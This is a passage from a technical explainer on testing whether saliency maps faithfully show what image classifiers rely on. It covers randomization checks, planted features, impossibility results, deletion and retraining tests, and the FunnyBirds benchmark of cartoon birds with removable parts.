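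In the other test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network could only memorise the label given to each image, so it did no better than chance on new images, despite reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training set. If its saliency maps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't explain how images relate to labels.

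Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It computes an input gradient but discards negative values each time the gradient passes back through a ReLU, which gives cleaner-looking maps. These maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were random, and they still highlighted most of the digit when the model had been trained on shuffled labels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

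In the integrated gradients map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. The signs of the map's values, which show whether a pixel raises or lowers the score, no longer matched the original, but a viewer who sees only brightness would miss this change.

The shape survives because, with a black baseline, integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the photograph. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of gradients, the image's structure still dominated the result. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that this multiplication carries the image's patterns into the map whatever the model's weights are.

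Even without the multiplication, a random network can produce a sensible-looking map. Take a network with one convolutional layer, which slides a 3-by-3 filter $w$ over a greyscale image, applies ReLU and adds up the results to get an output $\ell$. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q \in N(p)} a_q\, w_{pq}$$

where $N(p)$ is the 3-by-3 block of positions around $p$, $w_{pq}$ is the filter weight that applies to pixel $p$ when the filter is centred on $q$, and $a_q$ is 1 if the filter's output at $q$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In an evenly coloured area the filter gives the same output everywhere, so all the pixels have the same gradient. Along an edge the outputs differ from one position to the next, and the edge appears in the map. A random filter can do this as well as a trained one. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary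 edge detector, a program that uses no network at all, and its pictures looked strikingly like some saliency maps.

A cat's eye has many edges, such as those between the pupil and iris and between the iris and lids. A saliency method that mostly traces edges could therefore highlight the eyes for any network, even one that was never trained on cat images. The Hacker News user reported no randomization test, so edge tracing remains a possible explanation for the home-made classifier's maps.

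### What the randomization tests can't settle

The result of a randomization test depends partly on the images. Most ImageNet photographs show one object in the middle, and a random network may respond to it because there is little else in the picture. The maps for the trained and random networks can then look alike even if the attribution method works.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for an untrained network, but only the espresso for one trained on the task. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, therefore passed this one, as did the plain gradient.

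Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. The first is that noise scores well. One of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used to compare two maps $A$ and $B$ is the structural similarity index, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how much the two maps vary together, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each varies on its own, and $C$ is a constant. For two unrelated patterns of random dots, $\sigma_{AB}$ is about zero, so the similarity is low. A program that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would therefore appear very sensitive to the weights and pass the test. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they did well.

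Their second objection is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, no layer above them can use it, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful map should leave the grass unmarked in both cases. Binder and colleagues made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) before and after randomizing everything above layer 12 of VGG-16. Both sets of maps marked facial features and the outline of a fish, but not a lake or the grass.

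They also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients in a test that covers parts of the image. Some of these researchers helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome. But the argument about noise is mathematical and holds whichever method one prefers.

Small changes can also make a method pass the tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) uses the gradients of all the classes' logits instead of only the chosen class's. With that change, both LRP and multiplying the gradient by the input pass.

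A method that fails the weight test is therefore suspect, although the images or the similarity measure may have caused the failure. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. Grad-CAM passed, yet Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that most methods in its family can mark parts of an image that the model cannot use. Still, people sometimes treat a pass as proof. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports the weight test on a vision transformer and says the low similarity suggests that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

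### Planting a feature for the map to find

A stricter test needs a network already known to rely on a particular feature. Putting a watermark on every cat photograph doesn't guarantee that the network will use it, because the network could recognise the cats instead. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by making the original photographs useless for predicting the label.

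In one experiment, researchers collected photographs of birds from easily confused species, took two species at a time, and gave each photograph one of two labels at random. They then altered only the photographs with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring an area or shifting the colours. Nothing about the birds themselves predicted the label, so a network that ignored the alteration could expect to be right only half the time. The researchers trained 100 networks, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy, which required using the alteration.

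For these networks, the researchers measured what share of the map fell inside the altered region $F$:

$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$. The share should be close to 100%. They tested input gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and SHAP (which estimates a feature's average effect when it joins different combinations of the others). None came close to 100% consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69%, but the altered regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a map that highlighted everything equally would have scored 40%.

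The maps were often better at revealing a watermark's presence than its absence. Its absence was just as informative to the network, because it indicated a negative label, but an empty corner contains little to highlight. As a network became more accurate during training, it must have relied more on the alteration, yet for most combinations of method and alteration, the share of highlighting in the altered region did not clearly rise. None of the methods reliably found the less visible alterations, which are the ones a person is most likely to need help finding.

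Random labels also avoid a weakness of earlier tests. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared maps from networks trained so that some features should matter more to one network than to another, and found some methods more likely to credit unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues object that a network in such a test may not use the feature its designers intended. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network that reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge of each image, although the researchers had also planted informative objects in the centre. A map that left the centre dark would have been correct, but it would have scored lower on a test based on the assumption that the network used every planted object.

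Zhou and colleagues recommend first trying the attribution method in a "dry run" on a network that must use a known feature. For the cat-and-dog classifier, someone could relabel the photographs at random and slightly tint the eyes in every photograph labelled "cat". A network that then did well would have to be using the tint. If the maps for that network missed the eyes, the method couldn't be trusted to find a feature of that size in the original classifier.

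### A limit on integrated gradients and SHAP

Planted features show that methods do fail. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that one group of methods must fail at certain questions. The theorem applies to methods with two properties. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for the baseline:

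$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X)$$

where $\Phi_j$ is the value for feature $j$, $f$ is the model and $\mu$ is the baseline, which may be one image or many. A method is linear if, whenever the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, it gives each feature the same value as it would if that feature's function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust them.

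Suppose the strength of the eye evidence, $e$, is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the photograph. In network A, the cat score equals $e$. In network B, the score rises twice as fast, reaches 1.5 at $e = 0.75$, and then falls to 1 at $e = 1$. Integrated gradients gives the eyes a value of 1 in both networks, because both scores go from 0 to 1. But making the eye evidence slightly stronger raises the score in A and lowers it in B, and a viewer can't tell from the map which will happen. A value of zero is just as ambiguous, because a score could rise and then fall back to where it started.

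Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this to models with many features. They consider a viewer who has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the photograph, for example whether the output rises or falls with a feature, or whether it responds to the feature at all. If the viewer sees only the attribution, no rule for deciding can guarantee better results than random guessing. Three conditions must hold:

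- The feature can vary continuously around its value in the photograph.
- The baseline includes values outside the range the viewer is asking about. A black image normally does.
- The model could have been almost any function made of straight pieces. Neural networks with ReLU meet this condition if they are large enough.

The guarantee covers the worst case among all these models, so a particular map may still be right, and someone who knows more about the data or the training might rule out the worst-case models. But the researchers also found failures on average, both for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets.

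Despite the theorem, an input gradient still shows the effect of very small changes, and most attribution methods work for linear models. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on suitably altered inputs. To find out whether a watermark matters, for example, one would change the watermark.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, for very simple functions of a single group of correlated features. Separate scores for each feature cannot represent these functions, but a score for the group can. The pair of eyes in the earlier occlusion example may be such a case. Occlusion missed them because either eye alone was enough for the full score.

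### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They deliberately analysed the scans without correcting for the thousands of comparisons involved, as was common at the time. Some of those comparisons will look significant by chance, so parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions.

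*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks have the same problem. Saliency maps and several other techniques, including some that intervene inside the network, have produced convincing explanations of networks with random weights. In the paper's demonstration, a simple classifier given the internal activity of an untrained language model could partly predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. The model had learned nothing about reviews, but its activity still carried information about the words it had received.

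The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical finding and test it against explicit alternatives. For the cat-and-dog classifier, let $T$ be the share of the map that falls on the eyes, averaged over many photographs. Make $B$ copies of the network with random weights, measure the same share $T_b$ for each, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}$$

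Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, because the smallest possible value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

The size of the difference also matters. Suppose the eyes cover 2% of the pixels and receive 12% of the map. If they receive 10% of the map in random networks, most of the effect comes from the saliency method or the network's design. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that results like this, which are large compared with chance but small compared with a random network, are harder to deal with than the missing correction in the salmon study.

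Comparing the saliency map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels shows whether the highlight depends on the difference between cats and dogs, and using a partly trained network instead shows when the highlight appears. Several of these checks require no retraining and take little compute, even for large models.

Statistics can't show which of two explanations is right if both fit the evidence equally well. The paper calls this non-identifiability and considers it the deeper problem. Researchers should then report all the explanations that fit instead of picking one. For example, a highlight on the eyes fits both pupil shape and iris colour, so a report of the map should name both.

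### What people learn from maps

A person can still misread a map that passes every test. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give the example of a map that highlights a cat's ears and leads the viewer to conclude that ears matter most to the network. They warn that a striking picture can make people feel strongly that they understand, whether or not it is accurate, and compare such pictures to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own ideas in an inkblot. Edges are especially likely to mislead because people naturally notice them, so a map that merely traces edges tends to look right.

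Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much people learn from saliency maps. They asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 photographs, and paid them 50 pence for each correct prediction. For each photograph, everyone saw 12 similar examples with the network's results: six where it had correctly found the animal, three where it had missed the animal and three where it had reported one that wasn't there. Half the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples. Half of those with maps, and half of those without, saw the network's scores. Participants also named two or three features they thought the network used and two or three they thought it ignored.

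People who saw saliency maps correctly predicted whether the network would recognise an image 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't see them, a difference that was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.045$). Guessing would get 50%, and the difference amounts to less than one extra correct answer over 14 photographs. Knowing that a network responds to a particular feature, such as a cat's eyes, apparently doesn't help people much in predicting whether it will recognise a new image. The maps did affect what people noticed, as participants who saw them mentioned more of the highlighted features. The researchers couldn't tell whether this drew attention away from properties that maps rarely show, such as an image's overall colour.

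This result concerns one attribution method, one network and two kinds of animal. But an earlier experiment, which Leavitt and Morcos describe, found that saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about images.

Maps have helped people find a fault when it was obvious. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a study of a classifier trained on wolves in snow and huskies without snow. People trusted it less after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, which fills much of a photograph and clearly isn't part of a wolf. A viewer could easily see nothing wrong with a map that highlights a slit pupil, because the pupil is small and belongs to the animal. Alqaraawi and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting words in a text increased people's trust in a model's predictions, even when the words were random.

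### Scoring maps by what people expect

User studies are slow, so researchers often score maps automatically by how well they overlap with the object or with parts that people have marked. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, use a collection of bird photographs in which people have marked 15 points, on parts such as the beak, wing and tail. One of their scores compares the average brightness of the map around these points with its average brightness on the rest of the bird:

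$$R = \frac{\text{average brightness near the marked points}}{\text{average brightness on the rest of the bird}}$$

A score above 1 means that the map favours the marked parts.

Scoring a map by its agreement with people is a circular test of faithfulness, because it assumes that the network uses the parts people marked, which is what the map was meant to test. A program that drew bright spots on the 15 points without using the network at all would get an excellent score. If a network recognised water birds by the water, a faithful map would score badly, while a misleading map that highlighted the beak would score well. Zhou and colleagues also say that agreement with people is evidence only of plausibility.

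Kibria and Lafond measure how much a saliency map overlaps the marked parts of the image separately from how faithful it is, which they test by masking parts of the image. They used the same attribution methods to compare two networks with the same design, one first trained to write captions and the other to classify. After both had trained to classify birds, the caption-trained network's maps were closer to the marked parts and fell less on the background, and masking the highlighted regions affected it more, though it was no more accurate. If the attribution methods highlighted beaks regardless of the network, that would not explain a difference between the two, so the comparison suggests that the networks work differently, but it doesn't establish that either relies on beaks.

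### Training a model to produce the expected map

If overlap is a poor measure of faithfulness, using it as a training goal is riskier still. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to answer questions about images, using boxes that people had drawn around the part of each image needed for the answer. The model received one reward for a correct answer, another for the right format and a third equal to the share of its saliency map that fell inside the box. They used a new kind of saliency map, which adds up each image patch's direct contributions to the words the model produces.

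In the larger of two models, training with the map reward raised the share of the map inside the box from 19.3% to 30.1%, and the share of images whose brightest point fell inside the box from 24.5% to 38.6%. Part of this increase came from training in general, since a model trained without the map reward reached 25.3% and 32.6%.

The model with the map reward also did 1.5% better across nine benchmarks than the one without it. A version that received only the map reward, with none for correct answers, was just 0.6% behind the full version. This is some evidence that the reward changed how the model handled images as well as how its maps looked.

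Gong and colleagues describe a high overlap between the maps and the boxes as a sign of faithful reasoning, but the boxes record what people consider relevant, so a higher overlap doesn't show that the maps became more faithful. The researchers tested their maps by removing the highlighted pixels, and the maps did as well as or better than most rival methods. However, they ran this test on the original 3-billion-parameter model, before it was trained with the map reward. That training might make a model rely more on the boxed region, or it might shift the model's direct contributions there while the model uses other parts of the image indirectly, which the map wouldn't show. The researchers acknowledge that their map may not be the most faithful kind available; they chose it partly because it is fast.

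One way to find out would be to cover the boxed region and see whether this hurts the model's accuracy more than it did before training. Until someone does this, a highlight in the expected place is weaker evidence from a model trained this way than from an ordinary one, because the training rewarded the highlight itself.

### When the map departs from human attention

A saliency map that highlights an unexpected region may still mark good evidence. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) compared maps from a large vision-language model with maps of what people found important when answering the same questions. When asked what type of tennis court a photograph showed, the model correctly answered clay. Its map highlighted the orange surface and the lines, while the human map focused on the player. The model also correctly identified the direction of travel in a photograph of people rowing. There, its map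 highlighted the oars and the splash, while the human map followed the body of the boat.

In both cases the model's map seems to explain the answer better, since a player is little help in identifying the surface of a court. But the model can also highlight something unexpected when it is wrong. When asked which sex used a restroom, it answered "both". Its map highlighted the sinks and largely missed the urinal, which showed that the room was for men. Disagreement with people therefore doesn't show whether the model has found a valid cue or overlooked an important one. Shen chose these examples to illustrate the point, so they don't show how often each happens.

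The amount of disagreement also depends on the method used to make the map. For the same model, the average rank correlation with the human maps was 0.02 with Grad-CAM, −0.15 with an older method that combines gradients and attention, and 0.17 when the older method used only the last 12 layers. With GLIMPSE, Shen's own method, it was 0.25. A researcher with only the first two figures might have concluded that the model looks at images very differently from people. The highest figure isn't necessarily the most accurate, because Shen compared GLIMPSE's settings by their agreement with people and reported the ones that scored best. Some of its lead may therefore come from tuning.

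### Precautions before believing a highlight on the eyes

A viewer who has already seen a bright patch over the eyes can easily think of a reason for it. The first of these precautions is possible only before the viewer opens the maps.

1. Write down the expected feature and its rivals, and what the map should look like for each. For the cat-and-dog classifier, the list might include slit pupils, iris colour, ears, muzzle and background. Slit pupils and iris colour would give the same map, so the list already identifies a question that no map will settle.

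2. Run the randomization test on the same photographs, and compare the share of the map on the eyes with the share in randomized copies of the network. If the two are close, stop there and try another method. A dry run with tinted eyes will show whether the method can detect a feature that small.

3. Compare several methods that work in different ways, such as Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, and choose them in advance. If they disagree, work out what each one measures before deciding which to believe. Keeping only the map that matches the expected feature would defeat the purpose of writing it down. Agreement is encouraging, but methods that share an assumption can share a mistake.

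4. Look at many photographs, selected at random, and include the classifier's errors. A handful can easily mislead: if the eyes are bright in 30% of all maps, five random maps will include none of them about 17% of the time. Count how often the eyes are bright for cats and for dogs, and for correct and wrong predictions. If they are equally bright whether the classifier is right or wrong, the highlight doesn't explain its errors.

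5. State a prediction that could turn out to be false. Leavitt and Morcos recommend using maps as a source of hypotheses, which other methods can then test. "The classifier pays attention to eyes" is too vague, because almost any result would fit it. A better prediction is that the classifier will recognise at least 10 percentage points fewer cats when their eyes are closed than when the same cats have them open. If the difference is smaller than that, the prediction has failed, however bright the eyes are on the map.

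## Does the prediction change when the highlighted part is removed?

If a classifier relies on a cat's eyes, its score for "cat" should fall when the eyes are removed. Removing the highlighted part and running the network again is therefore the most direct check on a saliency map. But the removed pixels have to be replaced with something, and the network may react to the replacement. The network may also use other cues, such as the ears, and give almost the same score.

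### How to run the test

The tester first has to choose the region to remove. For the cat-and-dog classifier, the tester would outline both eyes in each photograph and cover them together. If only one eye is covered, the network can still use the other to make the same prediction, and the test would miss its reliance on eyes.

The next step is to replace the highlighted part with a grey or black patch, the average colour of the image, a blur, or new pixels that match the surroundings. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that replacing pixels with a fixed value doesn't necessarily remove information. For example, two black ovals over a cat's eyes still show where the eyes were and how far apart.

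The tester then compares the logit for "cat" before and after the removal. The predicted label alone is too crude, because it can stay the same while the logit falls a long way. The tester also records the logit for "dog", because an equal drop in both logits leaves the difference between them unchanged.

Covering any part of a cat may lower the score a little, so the test also needs controls. The tester covers other regions of the same size, such as patches of cheek or forehead, and subtracts the average effect. With $m$ control regions $R_1, \dots, R_m$, the effect specific to the eyes is

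$$E = \big[S_c(x) - S_c(x \setminus \text{eyes})\big] - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[S_c(x) - S_c(x \setminus R_j)\big]$$

where $x \setminus R$ is the photograph with region $R$ replaced. If covering the eyes costs 4.0 and covering equal patches of cheek costs 3.5, only 0.5 is specific to the eyes. DeGrave and colleagues used a control of this kind when they swapped random patches of X-rays as well as laterality markers.

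The controls should match the eyes in shape as well as size, so scattered dots would be a poor control for two covered eyes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed pixels from photographs of 200 bird species and trained new networks on the damaged images. Accuracy was 71% when they removed half of each image as scattered pixels, but 28% when they removed half as a single rectangle. A scattered pixel usually has neighbours of nearly the same colour, whereas a rectangle can remove the whole head.

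### Deletion and insertion curves

Covering the eyes tests a claim about one part of the image. To score a whole map, researchers remove pixels in the order of importance the map assigns. *RISE* (2018) proposed two scores of this kind. It also introduced an attribution method of the same name, which covers random parts of the image many times and assigns more importance to the regions that were visible when the model's score was high.

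The deletion curve starts with the intact photograph. The program removes the most important pixels first and records the probability of the class after each step. If the map is right, the probability falls steeply and the area under the curve is small. The insertion curve starts with a blank or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so a good map gives a steep rise and a large area. With $K$ steps, the area is roughly

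$$A = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} P_c(x_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the image after $k$ steps. Suppose that deleting pixels in one map's order gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, while another map's order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The areas are 0.32 and 0.56, so the first map is better by this measure.

The two curves can rank maps of the same network differently. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps tend to do better on deletion, while spread-out maps tend to do better on insertion because they bring in useful secondary details early. The paper prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the original photograph, whereas insertion starts from a black image, which is far from it.

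### A masked photograph is unlike the training photographs

The main objection to all these tests is that a masked image is out of distribution. If a classifier was trained on ordinary photographs, its score for a cat with grey squares over its eyes might fall just because the training set had no images like that.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels in each image were replaced with the average colour. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, and the first network failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

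Masks can also bias a network towards a particular answer. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied the biases that come from blacking out pixels. In one example from *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a model seems to base its prediction on the pattern of the mask instead of the visible parts of the image. Vision transformers are much less affected, and because they work on patches, researchers can leave a patch out instead of blacking it out.

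Control regions remove only some of this bias. A grey patch on a cheek may disturb the network less than the same patch in the middle of the face, and two dark ovals on the forehead could look like a second pair of eyes. Researchers have therefore also tried retraining the network on damaged images, filling the gap realistically, and including images with missing parts in the original training.

### Retraining after removal

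Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They computed a saliency map for every training and test image and replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. Then they trained five networks from scratch on each damaged dataset and averaged their accuracy. Because these networks were trained on damaged images, a large fall in accuracy suggests that the missing pixels contained information that the remaining pixels don't.

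They first tried this on artificial data in which each example was a list of 16 numbers, four of which were informative. They ranked the numbers in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when they had removed only useless numbers, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless numbers.

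On ImageNet and two collections of food and bird photographs, input gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of the pixels and no better than an edge detector. All three had appeared to work when the model was not retrained. Two other methods did far better than the random ranking. Both combine maps from 15 noisy copies of the image, one by averaging the squares of the maps and the other by computing their variance.

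ROAR has a serious weakness as a test of whether a particular classifier uses eyes, because it measures newly trained networks. If someone removed the eyes from every training photograph, a new network could learn to use ears and be just as accurate. That would show the task doesn't require eyes, but the original network might still depend on them. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they test a different model, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original one too.

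Hooker and colleagues also warn that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is gone. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, with three attribution methods, including integrated gradients, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. The paper used only this small dataset because ROAR requires new training for every method and every level of removal. Hooker and colleagues had made 540 damaged datasets and trained five networks on each.

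*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new networks can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a map highlights the whole cat, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a cat-shaped hole, and the networks can use its shape to identify the cat.

Song and colleagues also found that blurring a map usually improves its score, even though they blurred the maps without using the network or the photograph and so couldn't have added any information about the network. After blurring, the new networks' accuracy fell further in 76 of 81 comparisons, which counts as a better result. A second smoothing method improved the score in 74 of 81. Blurring a map means that pixels are removed in blocks, which lowers accuracy more than removing scattered pixels does.

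Their proof uses an image with two pixels, each black or white at random, where the first pixel alone determines the label. Suppose a badly trained network relies on the second pixel. A faithful map marks the second pixel, and removing it does not lower a retrained network's accuracy. Another map marks the first pixel for every network. Removing that pixel leaves a retrained network guessing, so this map gets the better ROAR score although it contains no information about the network.

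### Filling the gap realistically

Another approach keeps the original network and makes the damage less visible. ROAD, short for "remove and debias", fills the missing pixels with a noisy blend of their surroundings. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, compute the score by removing the same share of pixels twice, once starting with the most important and once with the least important:

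$$\text{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\Big[P_c(x \text{ without the least important } k) - P_c(x \text{ without the most important } k)\Big]$$

They used shares $k$ of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A good map gives a high score, because removing the unimportant pixels should do little harm and removing the important ones should do a lot. Each removal serves as a control for the other, since both remove the same share of pixels, though not necessarily in the same shape.

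To test whether worthless maps can do well on such scores, Domeniconi and colleagues made three. One had random values, one was 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels, and one was 1 everywhere except at one pixel. A popular older score, Average Drop, multiplies the photograph by the map and measures how far the network's confidence falls. On this score, the 0.5 map did about as well as maps from real attribution methods, presumably because the multiplication only darkens the photograph and leaves everything recognisable. All three maps got low scores on ROAD.

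ROAD also has limits. It depends only on how a map ranks the pixels, so it can't show whether the eyes matter slightly more than the ears or far more. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a map to the power of one eighth, which makes faint areas much brighter, the ROAD score stayed at 0.71. Song and colleagues also found that blurry maps kept their advantage with ROAD's way of filling gaps. Blurring improved the results in 78 of 81 comparisons.

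A generative model can produce a more convincing replacement than a blend of nearby pixels, but it may restore the feature that the test was meant to remove. If a cat's eyes are removed, the generative model is likely to fill the gap with new ones. The test then compares one pair of eyes with another, so an unchanged score doesn't mean that eyes are unimportant. Deliberately editing the eyes is useful for finding out which of their properties matters. If the generative model fills the gap with smooth fur instead, the picture may look realistic in every detail, but a cat without eyes is still unlike any cat in the training photographs.

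### Birds with removable parts

The mismatch disappears if the network has seen incomplete animals during training. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset of computer-generated cartoon birds for this purpose. Each bird has a neutral body and five removable parts, drawn from 4 beak, 6 wing, 4 foot, 3 eye and 9 tail designs. These allow 2,592 combinations, of which the researchers picked 50 at random as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

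In half of the training images, the researchers removed a random number of parts, from none to all five, so a bird without eyes is an ordinary image for these networks. A bird without a tail may fit several species, so every species that has all the remaining parts counts as correct, with equal probability. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one never turns it into a complete bird of another species. The researchers confirmed that a network can't do better than guessing when all five parts are missing, so the background doesn't reveal the species.

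To test a map, they remove one part at a time and record how much the logit of the correct species drops. They then add up the map's values within the outline of each part, slightly enlarged to include its edges, and check whether the map ranks the parts in the same order as the drops. The single-deletion score over $N$ test images is

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho\big(\mathrm{PI}(x_n),\, \Delta(x_n)\big)$$

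where $\mathrm{PI}(x_n)$ lists the map's totals for the five parts, $\Delta(x_n)$ lists the five drops, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. For five parts without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{p} d_p^2$$

where $d_p$ is the difference between the two ranks of part $p$. If the drops put the eyes first and the beak second, and the map only swaps those two, $\rho$ is 0.9. A perfect ranking in every image gives an SD of 1, unrelated rankings give about 0.5, and reversed rankings give 0.

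Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. Three used a version of LIME that only marks pixels as important or unimportant, so it couldn't rank the parts. The other 21 scored between 0.24 and 0.79. The best score, for RISE on a vision transformer, corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.58. Grad-CAM scored 0.75 on VGG16 but 0.55 on ResNet-50, where its ranking was barely related to the real effects of removing the parts.

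The methods were better at identifying which parts mattered than at ranking them by importance. For example, integrated gradients on VGG16 scored 0.95 on tests of whether the map covers the important parts and leaves out the unimportant ones, but 0.67 on single deletion. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the rankings may be weak because the methods are unreliable at measuring relative importance, or because a map with one value per location is too simple to describe what the network does.

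The results also apply only to networks trained on images with missing parts. Training on many birds without eyes may make a network rely more on other parts, which would change the reliance that the test measures. Using the method on the cat-and-dog classifier would require retraining it on cats and dogs with missing parts, and the new classifier might depend less on eyes than the old one. The birds are also much simpler than real animals, although the researchers report that realistic backgrounds and textures made little difference to the scores.

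*FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to medicine. It generates shapes that resemble lung nodules, with adjustable roundness, edge sharpness and spikiness, and assigns the diagnosis by a fixed rule. The correct rule is therefore known, but researchers still have to test whether a network has learned it.

### Newer methods on the same birds

Attribution methods have become only slightly better at this ranking since 2023. Myana, Jha and Wu introduced ERIG, a method related to integrated gradients, in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026). At each step along the path, ERIG divides the change in the score almost evenly among the pixels unless some have much larger gradients than others. They compared it with SmoothGrad and IDGI, a related method that weights pixels by the square of their gradient. ConEx, from Elisha and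 colleagues, combines a saliency map with maps of where the network detects particular concepts. The table shows single-deletion scores for these methods and three older ones.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| IDGI | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
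| ERIG | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| ConEx | 0.64 | not reported | not reported |

Small differences in this table mean little. When Hesse and colleagues trained the same kind of network twice, a method's score changed by up to 0.03, which is more than the gap between ERIG and SmoothGrad on two of the three networks. ConEx has the highest score on ResNet-50, but its average rank correlation is only 0.28. Elisha and colleagues also gave ConEx the five bird parts as its concepts in this test, an advantage the other methods didn't have.

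*Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) reproduced the published scores for RISE to within 0.005 on all three networks. It also compared maps with the effects of two other kinds of intervention on the birds, and stresses that this comparison answers a different question. KernelSHAP, which estimates importance by deleting parts of the image, did best on an ImageNet test based on the same kind of deletion, but not on the other interventions. A high score can therefore partly reflect a similarity between how a method makes its maps and how the test removes parts of the image.

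### When one part backs up another

Removing parts one at a time has a weakness that no replacement can fix. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a network trained on incomplete birds gives the correct species these logits:

| Image | Logit | Drop from intact bird |
|---|---|---|
| Intact bird | 8.0 | – |
| Without eyes | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Without beak | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Without eyes and beak | 1.0 | 7.0 |

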